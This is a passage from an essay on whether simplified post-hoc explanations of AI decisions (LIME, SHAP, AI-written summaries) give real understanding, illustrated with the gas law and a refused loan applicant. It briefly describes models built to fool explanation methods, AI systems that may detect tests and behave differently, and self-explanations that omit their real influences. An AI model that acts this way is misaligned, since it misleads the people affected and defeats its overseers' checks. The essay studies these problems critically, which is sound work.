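Here n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. The law assumes that gas molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate falsehood an idealisation.

Physicists know when this falsehood matters. The van der Waals equation accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, so it gives a rough estimate of the ideal gas law's error. The table compares the two equations for one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 27°C.

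| Volume | Pressure, ideal gas law | Pressure, van der Waals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.4% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% |

The ideal gas law is accurate enough for thin gases but inaccurate for compressed ones. It also shows more clearly than the more accurate equation that attraction between molecules hardly affects the pressure of a thin gas.

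Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution built by the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, but it let nitrogen from farms travel much further. Farms therefore got a disproportionate share of the blame. The limit was later removed. Both the law and the model contain falsehoods, but the gas law ignores something that barely changes the pressure, while the 5-kilometre limit changed the answer to who was polluting.

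### Understanding, or only the feeling of it

*Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that post-hoc explanations provide only "ersatz understanding". The reasons a surrogate gives need not be the model's actual reasons, or even have any causal connection to them, so readers may wrongly believe that they understand the model better. Babic and colleagues expect simple explanations to make doctors overconfident and to confuse investigations into mistakes. They make an exception for researchers, who can use many approximations to generate hypotheses and then test them.

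Fleisher replies in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that this objection would also rule out much of science. Like Rudin, he accepts that a surrogate works differently from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs. But the ideal gas law also misdescribes how real gases work and sometimes gives the wrong values, and students who learn it still come to understand gases better. Fleisher holds that people understand a decision if they grasp information about its causes and can use it, for instance to work out how a different input would have changed the result.

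He identifies three benefits of idealisations and argues that LIME has all of them:

- They make a complicated system simple enough to follow.
- They flag what makes no difference. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out unimportant parts of a photograph.
- They focus attention on one pattern by leaving out other things that do make a difference. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model of an infinite, asexual population, because this isolates the long-term benefit of returning favours. LIME ignores large changes to an applicant's circumstances to show the effect of small ones.

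A reader cannot tell whether a simplified explanation omits a feature because it is irrelevant or in order to focus on others. If LIME gives a feature a weight of zero, the feature may be irrelevant, it may matter only outside the neighbourhood, or LIME may have missed it. The bat model does not mislead biologists, because they know that bats reproduce sexually, but an explanation that omitted postcode could mislead Ms Lane, who did not know that the lender's model used it.

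Fleisher argues that nothing in principle prevents post-hoc explanations from giving understanding, but he concedes that successful uses may be rare at present, because explanation methods give conflicting results and models can be designed to make those results misleading. He also holds that someone who is refused a loan is owed the true reason. If the lender cites her income but something else determined the decision, it has failed to respect her right to an explanation, and Ms Lane's letter fails by this standard too.

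*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) answers Babic and colleagues by pointing to tasks that explanations help people do. Some studies have found that explanations help users predict a model's outputs. In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's predictions alone. Hatherley and colleagues add that human experts often misdescribe how they reached a judgement, and that medicine relies on their explanations anyway.

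This defence depends on evidence that varies from task to task. Haag's review found a much smaller average benefit, and DHInsights (2026) describes a new study of skin-lesion diagnosis in which adding explanations sometimes did more harm than good. The comparison with human experts also works less well for a refused applicant than for a doctor, because a doctor can examine the patient again and may not need to know how a colleague reached a diagnosis to judge it.

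Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in a footnote. A manager rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about how the change would affect the manager's own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but a colleague who finds the money will be turned down again, as Ms Lane would be after waiting a year.

### Saying where an explanation stops working

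Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also compare surrogates to scientific models but draw a more cautious conclusion. Engineers can use Newton's physics safely because they know it breaks down at very large and very small scales. Similarly, people who receive a surrogate need to know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. Otherwise, it is "at best" incomprehensible and "at worst misleading". Mittelstadt and colleagues think surrogates can be very useful to experts who know these limits, but doubt their value to the people affected by decisions.

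The philosopher Mary Hesse sorted a model's properties into those that match the real thing, those that do not, and those that nobody has checked. If an analyst measures only fidelity, the surrogate's reasons remain unchecked, and the lender misleads Ms Lane by presenting those reasons as if they were known to match the black box's.

Fleisher thinks that Mittelstadt and colleagues underestimate how much understanding an idealised model can give. But he also says that physicists understand the conditions under which the gas law works, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They differ mainly over whether people who are given a surrogate explanation can realistically be told its limits too.

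The most important limit for LIME is the size of the neighbourhood. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) shows that raising an input can appear to increase or reduce the score, depending on whether the line is fitted to a narrow or a wide range around the same point. A statement such as "more savings would help you" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the range over which it holds.

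The applicant who earned 48 thousand, just below the cut-off of 50 thousand, shows how stating the range can help. Suppose she estimates the cut-off from LIME's fitted line as the income at which the line is halfway between refusal (0) and approval (1).

| Incomes tried (thousands) | Slope | Estimated cut-off | True cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 48, 58 | 0.05 | 51.3 | 50 |
| 8, 48, 88 | 0.0125 | 61.3 | 50 |

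If she knows the range, she can see that the second estimate comes from much more widely spaced incomes and deserves less trust. To report the first line honestly, one would state that it covers incomes from 38 to 58 thousand, reproduces 75% of the variation in the model's outputs there, and gives one third at her own income, where the model gives zero.

### Sullivan's criteria

Sullivan offers a way to decide whether a particular simplification is acceptable. She asks four questions:

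1. What is the explanation for, and is this the right purpose in the circumstances?
2. What kind of idealisation is it, and why does that kind suit the purpose?
3. Does the explanation pass a test appropriate to that kind of idealisation?
4. Do the people who receive it understand its purpose and its limits?

As a working assumption, she treats LIME and SHAP as attempts at minimalist idealisation, which keeps the few factors that make a difference and distorts only the rest. The gas law is the standard example. She then describes two tests:

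- **Map:** the surrogate gives the same output as the model for every case.
- **Elimination:** removing any combination of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the model's decision unchanged.

A looser version of either test requires it to succeed only with some minimum probability.

The map test requires 100% fidelity, so it shares fidelity's weakness. When two features are always equal, a surrogate that uses the wrong one passes the map test on every real case but fails elimination, because changing the other feature alone can change the decision. The rule about time in the job would pass a map test that required only 90% fidelity, but it fails elimination for Ms Lane, because she would have got the loan in another postcode.

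Elimination can miss features that an explanation includes unnecessarily. A letter that cited both her postcode and her time in the job would pass, because it treats neither as irrelevant. To rule it out, we must also require that an explanation include no more features than it needs. As with SHAP, the result can also depend on which values replace the removed features.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as minimalist idealisations. Her evidence is partly indirect. She knew of no experiment that had applied the elimination test, and she relies on results such as those from the deceptive models that Slack and colleagues built to make explanations fail.

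Sullivan suggests that several explanations together might succeed where each fails alone. Chemists, for example, use two models of chemical bonds that rest on incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. Combining explanations might also help when explanation methods disagree, which Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, calls one of the biggest problems they face. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and she doubts that the approach would suit people outside engineering and auditing.

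A different purpose can justify leaving out even the main reason for a decision. Advice on how to get a loan next time can omit an applicant's sex or race, since she cannot act on them. Sullivan accepts this as long as the lender makes clear that it is giving advice and not explaining the decision. An applicant who reads the advice as an explanation could fail to realize that she has grounds for a complaint.

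### Two explanations compared

The table applies these criteria to the LIME line for the applicant on 48 thousand, with its range and fit stated, and to the rules that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students. Those rules left out race and gender, although the bail model used both.

| Criterion | LIME line with its limits stated | Bail rules without race and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Does it suit its purpose? | Yes for a developer studying decisions near 48 thousand, less so for an applicant who wants the exact cut-off | No, because the students were deciding whether to trust the model and objected to its using race or gender |
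| Does it state its limits? | Yes | Only through a general warning that explanations show correlations and not causes |
| Do its outputs match the model's? | Partly, with 75% of the variation reproduced | Almost always, with 98.2% agreement |
| Are the features it leaves out irrelevant? | Yes, since the model uses only income | No, wherever race or gender changes the decision |
| Do readers understand it? | Only if they know what the range and fit mean | No, since 88% trusted the model, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the model itself |

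Of the two explanations, the LIME line is more honest, even though it matches its model less closely. Fleisher's requirement that people get the true reason distinguishes them, whereas his three benefits would not, because leaving out race and gender looks just like flagging them as irrelevant.

The warning the students received shows that a general caveat is not enough. They needed to know that the model used race and gender. An explanation could have told them this and still left out how much each feature counted.

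Stating which range of inputs a simplified explanation covers and how closely it fits the model does not guarantee that the explanation is honest, because LIME can produce an excellent fit to a model built to fool it.

### Misleading without deceiving

An explanation misleads if it leaves its reader with a false belief that matters for her purpose. This can happen even when every statement in the explanation is true, and it doesn't always happen when some are false. Deception also requires someone who intends her to form that belief.

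| Case | Is anything in it false? | Does it mislead? | Does anyone intend to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher explains the gas law and its limits | Yes | No | No |
| An honest analyst tells Ms Lane that her time in the job was the reason | Yes | Yes | No |
| A lender tells Alice that a higher income and more experience would have got her the loan, to hide that being a man would have too | No | Yes | Yes |
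| A lender publishes fair-looking rules, but the auditor counts approvals and sees the gap | Yes | No | Yes |

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) defines deception partly by the explainer's aims. It starts from a reference model trained only to be accurate and a reference explanation method, such as LIME, and assumes the reader understands the method's flaws. A deceiver departs from these references to pursue other goals. By this definition, an ordinary LIME explanation is not deceptive even if it is wrong, and neither is an ordinary explanation of an unfair model. But the assumption about the reader is generous, since more than half of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed did not understand the scores in an explanation.

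Sullivan's questions are easier to apply because they are not about intent, although her title refers to "deceptive" explanations. An investigator can show that a postcode changed a decision without proving what the lender knew, and the harm to Ms Lane is the same either way.

Intent matters more when deciding what to do about a misleading explanation. An honest analyst who learns that a rule fails the elimination test can replace it, but a lender that wants to mislead will look for another explanation that passes whatever test the investigator uses. Such standards also cannot stop an explainer from choosing, among acceptable explanations, the one least likely to make people object, a risk Mittelstadt and colleagues point out.

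### When the user cannot follow the full reasoning

An AI system's reasoning may be so long or unfamiliar that its user can only read a summary. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose rules for explanations that an AI writes. The AI may leave out computational steps and secondary factors if what remains is true of the decision. It may also describe the decision more coarsely, as long as it keeps the factors that mattered and tells the reader that the description is approximate. It may never give reasons that the decision does not support. The higher the stakes, the less it may leave out.

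These rules come from a review of research and from interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, not from an experiment. The nursing staff wanted explanations that made sense for the patient or task at hand, and never asked how the algorithm worked. Writers of explanations can go wrong by ignoring these needs or by considering nothing else. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) contrasts faithful explanations that nobody can use with friendly stories that have little to do with what the model did.

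The hardest part of applying these rules is deciding which factors are secondary. A summary that describes Ms Lane's finances accurately but omits the postcode that tipped the decision would mislead her, even though every sentence in it is true. Meske and colleagues let experts in the field and the organisation using the system decide what a summary must always mention. In Ms Lane's case that organisation is the lender, which has a reason to leave out her postcode, so a regulator would be a safer choice.

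To judge what a summary leaves out, a user would need to know:

- whether it gives the reasons for a decision or only advice
- whether anything it omits would have changed the decision or what she should do next
- which kinds of information it never mentions, and who decided this
- how often independent checks of similar summaries have found important omissions

She could not establish most of this herself. She could ask the AI whether it had left out anything important, but its answer would be another self-explanation, and language models often fail to mention what influenced them.

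Someone with access to the system could check for omissions without following its reasoning. The elimination test requires only changing the omitted factors, rerunning the system and seeing whether the decision changes. With 20 omitted factors there are more than a million combinations, but the checker can sample them. If 300 randomly chosen combinations all leave the decision unchanged, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 would change it. Those few could still include an important one, so she should also test suspicious factors such as postcode separately. If the system does not always give the same answer for the same input, she would have to repeat each test.

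The method works best when the checker has a complete list of inputs, as with a loan form. In a long conversation or a large collection of documents, the decisive influence might be a phrase nobody thinks to change. Some decisions also take too much computation to rerun hundreds of times.

Fleisher points out that scientists face a similar problem, since they can understand evolution or the climate only through simplified models. They judge those models partly by how well the models predict what happens. But an AI system, unlike a gas, might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A company that sells the system may also prefer a flattering summary, so someone independent of the company should check it.

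Most users would have to rely on such checks without understanding them. Babic and colleagues compare this to doctors prescribing drugs without having read the clinical trials, because they know that a regulator and other experts have examined the evidence. They recommend testing medical AI in the same way, by how well it performs when its intended users work with it. Such trials could show that an AI makes good decisions, but checking whether its summaries give the real reasons for them would take separate tests.
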